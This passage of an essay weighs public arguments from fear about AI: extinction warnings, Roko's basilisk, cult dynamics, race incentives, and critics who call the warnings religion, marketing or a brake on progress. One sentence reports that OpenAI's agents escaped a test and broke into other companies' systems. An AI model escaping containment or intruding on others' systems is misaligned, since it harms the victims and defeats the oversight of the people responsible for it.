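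But the warnings may have shaped how people understood the breach. An engineer who had never heard that AI systems might pursue their goals in ways nobody intended might have seen it as an ordinary security failure. Suppose that among 1,000 engineers, 20 would sign the letter after hearing only the warnings, 50 after learning only of the breach, and 200 after both. Removing the warnings would lose 150 of those 200 signatures, and removing the breach would lose 180. Those losses add up to 330, more than the total number of signatures, so the credit can't be divided between the two causes.

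Isolating the effect of the warnings would require a comparison group, such as employees at similar companies who had heard about the breach but had heard few arguments about extinction. Nobody seems to have looked for one. Trump had access to the same warnings and news as Altman and came to a different conclusion, so even warnings and news together don't reliably persuade the people with the most power to act.

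The signatories also differed from the general public in Witte's terms. Their employers need them because they build the systems, and each of them could act that week by signing.

### All-or-nothing stakes

Some of the sharpest critics of alarm about AI share the worry. In *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* (Beam, 2025), a New York Times article about Ziz LaSota, Anna Salamon said the belief in either utopia or extinction was "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

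About eight billion people are alive, so someone who believes her work lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million can credit herself with saving 8,000 lives on average. Compared with that, breaking a promise or a law, or neglecting a child, will seem trivial to her. A leader who tells a group's members that their work matters this much can ask them for nearly anything, and they will struggle to find a reason strong enough to justify refusing.

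Salamon didn't say that the belief was false, or that it had caused the deaths around LaSota's group. Her explanation was that LaSota and her friends had come to the Bay Area hoping to be "main characters", found themselves among many other talented young people, and decided to be main characters anyway. Mowshowitz told Beam that if LaSota had never discovered rationalism, there was about a 55% chance she would be leading a different cult. If he is right, the community's ideas mattered, but less than LaSota herself did.

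Several people interviewed for Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* thought that Yudkowsky's early essays on reasoning supplied the raw material for a cult, although the article stresses that he has shown little interest in running one. The article describes that material as a promise that anyone who learns to think properly can join a small elite that will shape the future of humanity. This promise is more flattering than frightening, which suggests that it is riskier for a recruiter to tell a 20-year-old she may be one of the few people able to save the world than to tell her the world is in danger.

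The worst thing these warnings could lead to is violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that a radicalised young man who takes the book's title literally might see burning down a chief executive's house as the lesser evil. Somebody has thrown a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and somebody else fired on the home of a politician who had supported a data centre. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, connects both attacks with populist anger at corporate elites, so they are weak evidence that extinction warnings in particular lead to violence.

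*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* concedes that a treaty would rest on force, but says this force would be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A company director who knows the law can avoid that force by obeying it, a choice an arsonist's victims don't have. The book's premise also makes private violence pointless. If any group anywhere can end the world, destroying one company leaves all the others still working, with better security and more public sympathy. The rationalists Beam interviewed thought attacks on data centres would be counterproductive.

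Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, suggested to Beam that people live with the belief through "strategic hypocrisy". This means saving for retirement, and having children if you want them, even if you expect the world to end in five years. Brennan's reason is that people who live as though the world will end go insane. The advice answers Salamon's worry by limiting how much the estimate of the danger governs a person's life, without changing the estimate.

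### The race to build it first

A warning that a technology could kill everyone also advertises its power, and critics outside the community accuse AI companies of using such warnings as advertising. Insiders fear instead that their alarm brought the danger closer. Beam reports that by 2019 some members of the community felt they had sped up the arrival of runaway AI by encouraging so many talented people to work on it. This was an impression rather than a measured effect, and some of those people would surely have gone into AI anyway.

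Alarm can also start a race among people who already take the danger seriously. Suppose the head of a company believes that its superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, that a careless rival's would have a 30% chance, and that the rival will build one unless her company does so first. Building first seems to cut the risk from 30% to 20%. The rival's head reasons the same way about her company. Both companies race, and humanity faces a risk of at least 20% that it would have avoided if both had stopped. Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that slows down alone may achieve nothing except losing its lead.

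The book's title is well designed to counter this reasoning. If *anyone* builds it, everyone dies, so a careful builder has no advantage over a careless one and there is nothing to win. But this works only on readers who fully accept the claim. Mowshowitz's "probably" is enough to give companies a reason to race again, because each can tell itself that its own AI is a little less likely to kill everyone than a competitor's. A politician who believes only the part of the warning about AI's enormous power also has a reason to hurry.

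So this drawback applies mainly to warnings that are vague or only half believed. A campaigner can reduce it by saying plainly that nobody, including her audience, knows how to control such a system, and by asking for an agreement that binds every competitor at once.

### Is it better to say less?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes two camps among people who worry about AI. The incrementalists want to sound moderate and keep on good terms with universities, companies and governments. The other camp, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, thinks the public is sick of careful phrasing and might rise up against AI if somebody stated the case clearly. Alexander notes the coincidence that each side sincerely believes its position and also thinks its message is better publicity.

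Soares argued for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He wrote that many people who understand the danger are too cowardly about it, especially in Washington. In his view, their softened statements are at best useless because they don't direct attention to the real problem. At worst they do harm, because listeners notice something "fishy" when a person who claims to fear the end of the world talks only about transparency reports.

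He thought the book's endorsements were starting to show that courage works. His advisers on Washington had told him that the list did not quite fit what they expected people there to say in public. *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, mentions praise from former officials, including former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Endorsements show that respectable people will put their names to the message, but not that it has changed any policy.

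The website also gives a practical reason to speak openly. Some officials in Washington already agree about superintelligence but can't act unless many more officials join them, in America and abroad. A small rule about testing might get through a committee with little public attention, but a worldwide ban can't, so its campaigners have to explain their reasons to a great many people.

The moral argument for bluntness is that understating a danger misleads people, whether or not bluntness would persuade them. A doctor who thinks her patient has cancer but tells him he has "a health issue worth monitoring" has misled him, even if she meant to be kind, and he may choose a check-up in six months over surgery this week. Similarly, someone who expects extinction but talks in public only about job losses leads people towards remedies such as retraining schemes, which would do nothing to prevent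 extinction.

That doesn't mean she has to open every conversation with extinction. In the post, the entrepreneur objects only to making it the first sentence, and hopes that a parent who becomes interested because of her child's chatbot will go on to learn the rest. Starting with chatbots is honest if the campaigner cares about them and will say what else worries her when asked. If she recruits people to oppose data centres but privately wants their support for a treaty they have never heard of, they will have good reason to feel used when they find out.

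Blunt warnings also risk losing credibility if superintelligence takes a long time to arrive. A commenter on *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* feared that if present-day chatbots don't lead to superintelligence, people will accuse the movement of crying wolf, then ignore the danger when it is real five or fifteen years later. The book's claim is conditional and gives no date, so a decade without superintelligence wouldn't refute it, but most listeners won't remember the condition. The commenter wanted somebody prominent to say both that superintelligence would kill everyone and that it may be a long way off, but was unsure whether credibility works that way.

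Sincerity also doesn't show how likely the danger is. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think that is far too low, and they would mislead people if they pretended otherwise. But a reader who sees only their title won't learn that most of the researchers surveyed disagreed with it. They can give the 5% figure beside their own estimate without softening their warning, since even 5% would be alarming for a danger to everyone alive.

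## What have critics outside the community made of arguments from fear?

Outsiders know the punishment argument mostly as a joke. Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) calls it a meme for mocking LessWrong, or technology enthusiasts in general, and adds that it isn't clear how seriously anyone ever took it. But some critics use it seriously, as evidence against the people who now warn that AI could kill everyone. Others have little interest in the punishment argument and object to the warning itself, which they see as disguised religion, advertising for AI companies, or an obstacle to a technology that could save lives.

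### The charge of absurdity

RationalWiki makes the most careful version of this charge. Its article *Roko's basilisk* accepts that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky endorses the argument, but says they advocate "almost all of the premises". These include the beliefs that a superintelligence is coming, that a faithful copy of you is you, that two agents can strike a deal without contact, and that you should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous outcomes and act on the answer. If these beliefs imply that a benevolent machine would torture its own donors, at least one of them is probably wrong, and people who hold them all should worry even if they reject the conclusion.

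The wiki especially criticizes the multiplication. It says that Yudkowsky's institute used to claim that every dollar donated saved eight lives. That figure is suspect even apart from the basilisk. Counting only the eight billion or so people alive today, each dollar would have to lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, so a billion dollars would turn certain extinction into certain survival.

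However, the argument also needs premises that most LessWrong users reject, such as that a donor can predict an AI nobody has built, and that the AI wouldn't bluff. Rejecting either one is enough to avoid the conclusion about torture, and they can still accept the other premises. The warning about extinction depends on even fewer of the premises RationalWiki lists, since it doesn't involve copies of people or deals across time.

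Other critics draw conclusions about the believers' character. David Auerbach's July 2014 Slate article, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", portrayed LessWrong's users as "freaked out" by the basilisk. He said he worried less about the idea than about "people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality", and he distrusted anyone who combined messianic ambitions, certainty and a lot of money.

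Carl Brown, who comments on software as Internet of Bugs, used the basilisk to criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* reproduces the passage, in which he admits that the story has many versions and that some people who expect an AI catastrophe reject them all. He still thinks it shows how much power they attribute to a superintelligence. He also worries that the story affects how people think about AI from then on, because even those told not to take it seriously are left imagining a machine that could bring them back to life to torture them.

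He may be right, though nobody seems to have tested the claim. The effect could also go the other way, since someone who hears about the basilisk first may decide that every worry about AI is equally silly.

Much of what these critics had read was wrong. Rob Bensinger pointed out in 2015 that anyone with a few points on LessWrong could post there, so Roko's post didn't represent the forum's views. He also noted that Auerbach never established how many users believed its argument. According to LessWrong's page on *Roko's basilisk*, sites like RationalWiki spread the assumption that Yudkowsky had banned the subject because users accepted the argument.

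The story also changed as people retold it. Roko wrote that one person at the institute had nightmares. In the sentence Brown quotes from Slate, Yudkowsky says that Roko gave several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Yudkowsky had written in 2010 that the post did psychological damage to "at least some readers", but neither that remark nor Roko's mentions a breakdown. In The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, the AI tortures people who opposed or resisted its creation, whereas Roko's AI would punish its own supporters for giving too little.

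LessWrong's users helped keep the story going by giving attention to articles about it, which rewards websites funded by advertising. In a thread called *Another LessWrongers are crazy article*, one user observed that anyone who wanted the forum's attention only had to publish something about the basilisk or call LessWrong a cult.

Despite the misreporting, part of the charge stands, because some people were frightened. RationalWiki says that its editors wrote their article after distressed readers emailed them for help. It also cites a 2016 LessWrong survey question about whether people had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, and another 189 (11.8%) said yes, but only because they worry about everything. Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of the institute, said in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the idea seriously.

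Wikipedia's article, also called *Roko's basilisk*, treats the reports of panic as exaggerated. The survey doesn't contradict it, because having "ever" felt "any sort of anxiety" is much milder than panic. Only 75 people in that survey accepted the argument without qualification, so most of the 331 who reported some anxiety probably didn't believe it. One LessWrong commenter nevertheless took the distress as a sign that something was wrong with the kind of rationality the forum taught. Another asked why anyone should blame rationality, when G. K. Chesterton would have blamed atheism. To settle that, someone would have to tell the story to people who had never visited the forum and count how many became distressed.

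Reviewers have continued to use the basilisk against the book's authors. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* introduces LessWrong as a forum known for "fomenting fringe concepts" such as the basilisk. That may be a reason to read Yudkowsky with care, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can control a superintelligence. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* replies that when a book claims we are all going to die, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) offers more useful criticism, because its objection is to the book's case and doesn't depend on the basilisk.

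### The charge that it repeats religion

RationalWiki advises its readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". The resemblance is close, since the imagined AI is an all-powerful judge that raises the dead, as copies, and punishes those who heard the message but didn't do enough about it. The blog post that quotes Brown describes the scenario as a vengeful God casting people into hell, "nothing more, nothing less".

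In *Don't Read This Post*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2016) announced a paper on this likeness for a conference on implicit religion, the study of beliefs and practices that work like religion among people who don't call them religious. She wanted to see how people on forums like LessWrong drew a moral boundary between the religious and the secular while using ideas that resembled theology. She wrote that she wouldn't debate whether the argument was valid.

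*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* cites a copy of Roko's post, a screenshot of Yudkowsky's reply, his later comments, an autobiography he wrote in 2000, and Reddit threads in which people tried to defeat the basilisk. It also draws on press reports, science fiction and earlier scholarship, such as Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI*. It concludes that the thought experiment is indebted to older religious arguments, and that expecting the Singularity to be a being with a will of its own is an example of implicit religion. This conclusion is in tension with the users' open atheism, since they contrast their rationality with religion and mock believers as "Goddists".

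Documents like these are good evidence of how people argued in public, but not of what the many users who never wrote about the basilisk thought of it. A few of the documents, such as Slate's article, had also helped to spread the errors. Singler's announcement calls the AI "hypothetical, but inevitable", which makes the idea sound more like a prophecy than it was in Roko's post, where the scenario depended on people building a particular kind of AI.

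Singler also connects the basilisk with utilitarianism. She told The Last Word on Nothing, for its article *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, that utilitarianism's emphasis on numbers "can elide the messier aspects of human experience". That would help to explain why the basilisk is imagined as a god who tortures people on the basis of a calculation.

Other scholars have extended the comparison beyond the basilisk. Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* presents several articles on the subject. In one, Singler draws on her observations of transhumanists, online and in person, to describe both hope and despair about the end of the world as we know it. So the expectation that AI will bring paradise is as religious as the expectation that it will kill us. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*,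 call AI a millenarian project because its ultimate goal, a machine as intelligent as a human, always seems to lie in the future.

Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, offers a more personal explanation of why Yudkowsky believes AI will kill us all. He borrows the critic Frank Kermode's idea that we invent apocalypses to give history a beginning, middle and end, as our own lives have. Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda died in 2004, at 19, and Yudkowsky wrote afterwards that no sentient being deserves death. Watkins concludes that Yudkowsky has been writing against death all along. This reading is sympathetic, though the rest of the article is scornful, and Watkins admits that he can't say whether AI will one day kill us all.

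The religious form of a story about AI can still matter, because it affects how much we should learn from the fact that people tell it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is a mortal danger. If the chance that people would tell apocalyptic stories about AI is 90% when the danger is real and 80% when it isn't, hearing such a story should raise your estimate only to about 11%. If the chance is still 90% when the danger is real but only 10% when it isn't, your estimate should rise to 50%. The story's likeness to the Book of Revelation doesn't bring the estimate below 10% in either case. You would need evidence from outside the story to move it further.

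*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, all of whom predict a catastrophe. The essay raises the concern that hidden religious narratives lead the philosopher Toby Ord to overrate the danger from AI relative to climate change. But the example of climate scientists shows that an apocalyptic claim can be sound. Their forecast of floods and fires caused by human excess resembles a biblical prophecy, and we believe it because of their measurements. People who fear superintelligence have less evidence, since nobody has observed one.

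Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls failed predictions from Malthus to the Y2K computer bug, and notes that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Such failures are a good reason to discount a forecaster's confidence. But Shariatmadari concludes that somebody can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right", and that the rest of us have every incentive to disbelieve such a person.

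### The charge that fear makes AI look inevitable

In *What If We Could Have A Future?*, published in Defector on 9 September 2026, the journalist Albert Burneko brings the basilisk into an argument about the AI industry. He is responding to two people from the AI company Anthropic who wrote on Twitter that they and their colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. One of them put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

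Burneko observes that people who say this mostly go on building AI. He thinks they want everyone else to accept it as inevitable, so that the public stops asking "Should we?" and starts asking "How should we?" He suspects they are motivated by marketing and by the pleasure of believing that the fate of humanity depends on their work. He allows that some may be sincere, but his deeper complaint, which applies to them too, is that they don't believe in a future where people decide together not to permit such a technology. He sees the same trick in the basilisk, where people are supposed to imagine a fixed future and obey it before it arrives.

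That description fits how the threat is meant to work. A person who gives in to it stops asking whether anyone ought to build the AI and thinks only about how to please it. Roko doesn't fit the description well, because he concluded that people should change the design.

The philosopher Nick Land coined "hyperstition" in 1995 for a belief that helps to make itself true, as distinct from a superstition, which is merely false. A common example is the belief that Bitcoin's price will rise, which pushes the price up when enough buyers share it. Some writers have also applied the word to the basilisk, because if enough people feared a punishing AI and worked to appease it, they might build one.

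The same loop could run through investors. Suppose superintelligence would have a 20% chance of arriving by some date if nobody expected it, and that every percentage point of expectation brings in enough money to add half a point. If *p* is the chance of its arrival, and investors judge that chance correctly, then

*p* = 0.20 + 0.5 × *p*,

which gives *p* = 0.40. Expectation has doubled the chance. The investors are right to say 40%, and will find it hard to notice that half of it is their own doing.

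Warnings about AI may have drawn some people to build it. Transformer's review of the book says that Yudkowsky's early warnings about AI's power proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating", and turns immediately to the young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI. Arc remarks that, with hundreds of billions of dollars now going into the pursuit of human-level AI, we increasingly live in a work that Yudkowsky helped to write. Watkins adds that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested Yudkowsky deserves the Nobel Peace Prize, even though Yudkowsky wants to ban what OpenAI is trying to build.

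But the warning contains two predictions with opposite effects. An investor who hears that superintelligence would be enormously powerful has a reason to fund it. If he also believes that nobody could control it, he has a reason to keep his money and ask the government to stop everyone else. Belief in the first prediction tends to make it come true, while acting on the second tends to make it false. The loop that Burneko fears therefore requires an audience that believes the first prediction and disregards the second.

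Some insiders have sounded as fatalistic as he says. On April Fools' Day 2022, perhaps not entirely as a joke, Yudkowsky announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", on the grounds that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem. A reader could reasonably take that as permission to give up. However, Yudkowsky's later book answers no to "Should we?" and asks governments to forbid superintelligence altogether.

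The events of 2026 also count against Burneko's claim that alarmed insiders overwhelmingly don't want to slow down. Six weeks before his essay appeared, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies had asked for the means to slow down, and three days after it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his proposal to pace the industry. Jacob Coxon, one of the two people Burneko quotes, had resigned. Burneko wondered whether Coxon had given up the money he made at Anthropic, and NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity vested.

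Burneko was right on a narrower point, because neither the employees nor Amodei asked anyone to stop. A person who believes there is a 10% chance that her work will help to kill everyone needs to justify continuing it, even under better supervision. She might say that a more careless company would take her place. That may be true, but everybody in a race says this, and in saying it they treat the race as a fact of nature, just as Burneko describes.

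He is less convincing about the technology. He compares present AI to autocorrect and finds it laughable that it could exterminate anybody. Seven weeks before he wrote, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems. Those break-ins were nowhere near extermination, but they show that present AI can do things autocorrect can't.

### The charge that it serves companies and hides present harms

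Burneko's suspicion about marketing is part of a larger criticism from the political left. Watkins's article uses the best-known label for that criticism's target, the "TESCREAL bundle". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In 2024 they argued that these movements inherited ideas from eugenics, and that the race to build human-level AI in pursuit of the movements' utopia harms marginalised people now.

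In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and of paradise as two kinds of hype, because both exaggerate what AI products can do. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) argues that technology billionaires use grand stories about the far future to excuse the power they hold today.

A company could profit from fear in several ways. Saying that a product might end the world can make it sound worth buying. Politicians focused on superintelligence have less time for an illustrator whose work was used for training without her permission, or for a town whose electricity bills have risen. And a large company can afford to comply with safety rules that would ruin a small competitor. One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complained that climate change threatens billions of people and that the book hardly mentions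 it. Isbrücker (2024), in *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater*, suggests more mildly that focusing on extreme outcomes, good or bad, may obscure the larger facts about AI.

The claim that warnings about extinction distract from present harms is partly a question of fact. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that reading about extinction makes individuals care less about those harms, though they tested members of the public, not politicians.

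Even if AI companies profit from fear of AI, that doesn't show the fear is unfounded. A burglar-alarm salesman profits from fear of burglars, which is a reason to check the crime figures instead of taking his word, but burglars do exist. It is also unusual for an industry to advertise by saying its product could kill its customers, and tobacco companies spent decades denying that theirs could.

A company that used fear only to sell its products would probably keep the danger vague and favour rules it could easily meet. It wouldn't ask governments to close its most ambitious projects. The criticism is therefore worth taking seriously when an executive warns of extinction and raises money in the same month. It is much weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose proposed treaty would end the industry's main ambition.

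Their institute has had its own reasons to want attention, however. According to RationalWiki, in April 2014 the institute asked LessWrong's users to think up scary scenarios of AI taking over the world, for use in marketing. RationalWiki is a hostile source, and a vivid example can help people understand a real danger. But a donor would want to know whether the institute chose its examples because they were likely or because they were scary.

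### The charge that fear holds back progress

Critics who want AI developed faster think the danger in these warnings is imaginary and that delay is the real harm. The best known is Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies. RationalWiki quotes an early remark in which he said the smartest people he knew who worked on AI considered the "scaremongering" by people who didn't work on it lunacy.

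That argument has become less convincing, since many of the people now raising the alarm build AI for a living. Andreessen made a fuller case in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He described the fear of AI as a moral panic and said that the movement behind it had the features of a cult. He also compared its members to the Baptists who sincerely wanted American Prohibition and the bootleggers who stood to get rich from it. In his version, the Baptists are the sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers are executives who want rules that will keep out their competitors.

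Andreessen and the left-wing critics agree that fear of AI serves large companies, but he wants fewer rules and they want more attention to the harms that companies already cause. Andreessen's investments give him an interest too, and by his own reasoning that should make us check his claims rather than dismiss them.

Anna Salamon, a member of the community, has also used the word "cult" about its all-or-nothing beliefs. But the word describes how a group treats its members and what it asks of them. A cult could form around a true belief, and its leader's behaviour would not be evidence for or against that belief.

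Opponents of regulation also use apocalyptic language. Watkins reports that the investor Peter Thiel, who gave Yudkowsky's institute some of its early funding, has said that regulating AI hastens the antichrist. World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (2025) suggests that the basilisk explains Thiel's views because it is "the only thing that comes to mind". This is a guess about his private fears, and the threat he has named in public is the antichrist.

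The strongest argument for building AI quickly concerns people who are dying now. In a manifesto later in 2023, Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Roko gave his imaginary AI the same premise, that each day of delay causes more than 150,000 deaths. The manifesto also appeals to guilt, which readers are meant to relieve by building faster.

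The numbers are worth working through. At 150,000 a day, about 55 million people die each year. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths, so that waiting a year costs 55 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion. Waiting is then worthwhile, counting only people alive now, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

55 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

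If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the figure drops to about 0.07 points. Someone who thinks the risk is 20%, and that a year of safety research would cut it to 18%, should want to wait. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand and expects AI to prevent most deaths should want to hurry. That person should want to hurry even at a higher risk if they think a year's delay would only let a more careless developer catch up. So the two sides could agree that every death matters and still disagree about whether to wait. Calling the other side a cult or murderers doesn't resolve this, because they disagree about how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it.

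### Which criticisms apply to the threat and which to the warning

Some critics compare warnings about AI, as well as the basilisk, to Pascal's wager. One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applied the comparison to the book. According to RationalWiki, the writer Nick Szabo was thinking of people who expect a singularity when he coined the phrase "Pascal's scams" for bets on tiny chances of huge outcomes.

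Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* lists standard objections to the original wager, such as the many possible gods and the wrongness of believing something for the reward. These objections also count against obeying the punishing AI, but not against the claim that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, whether or not anybody believed in it. That claim may be mistaken, but the people who make it don't rely on a tiny probability. Even the 5% that the median machine-learning researcher gave in the survey Hoes and Gilardi cite is far too high for the comparison with Pascal's wager.

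The comparison to hell also applies mainly to the basilisk's threat, that people who don't help build the AI will suffer for it. The book's warning, that everyone will die if anyone builds the AI, involves no judge and no reward for the faithful, although many religions also expect the end of the world. The complaints about marketing, distraction and delay concern the warning, since no company markets its AI by threatening to torture people who didn't invest. Brown and the reviewers who bring up the basilisk to discredit the book confuse the threat with the warning, and Burneko partly does too.
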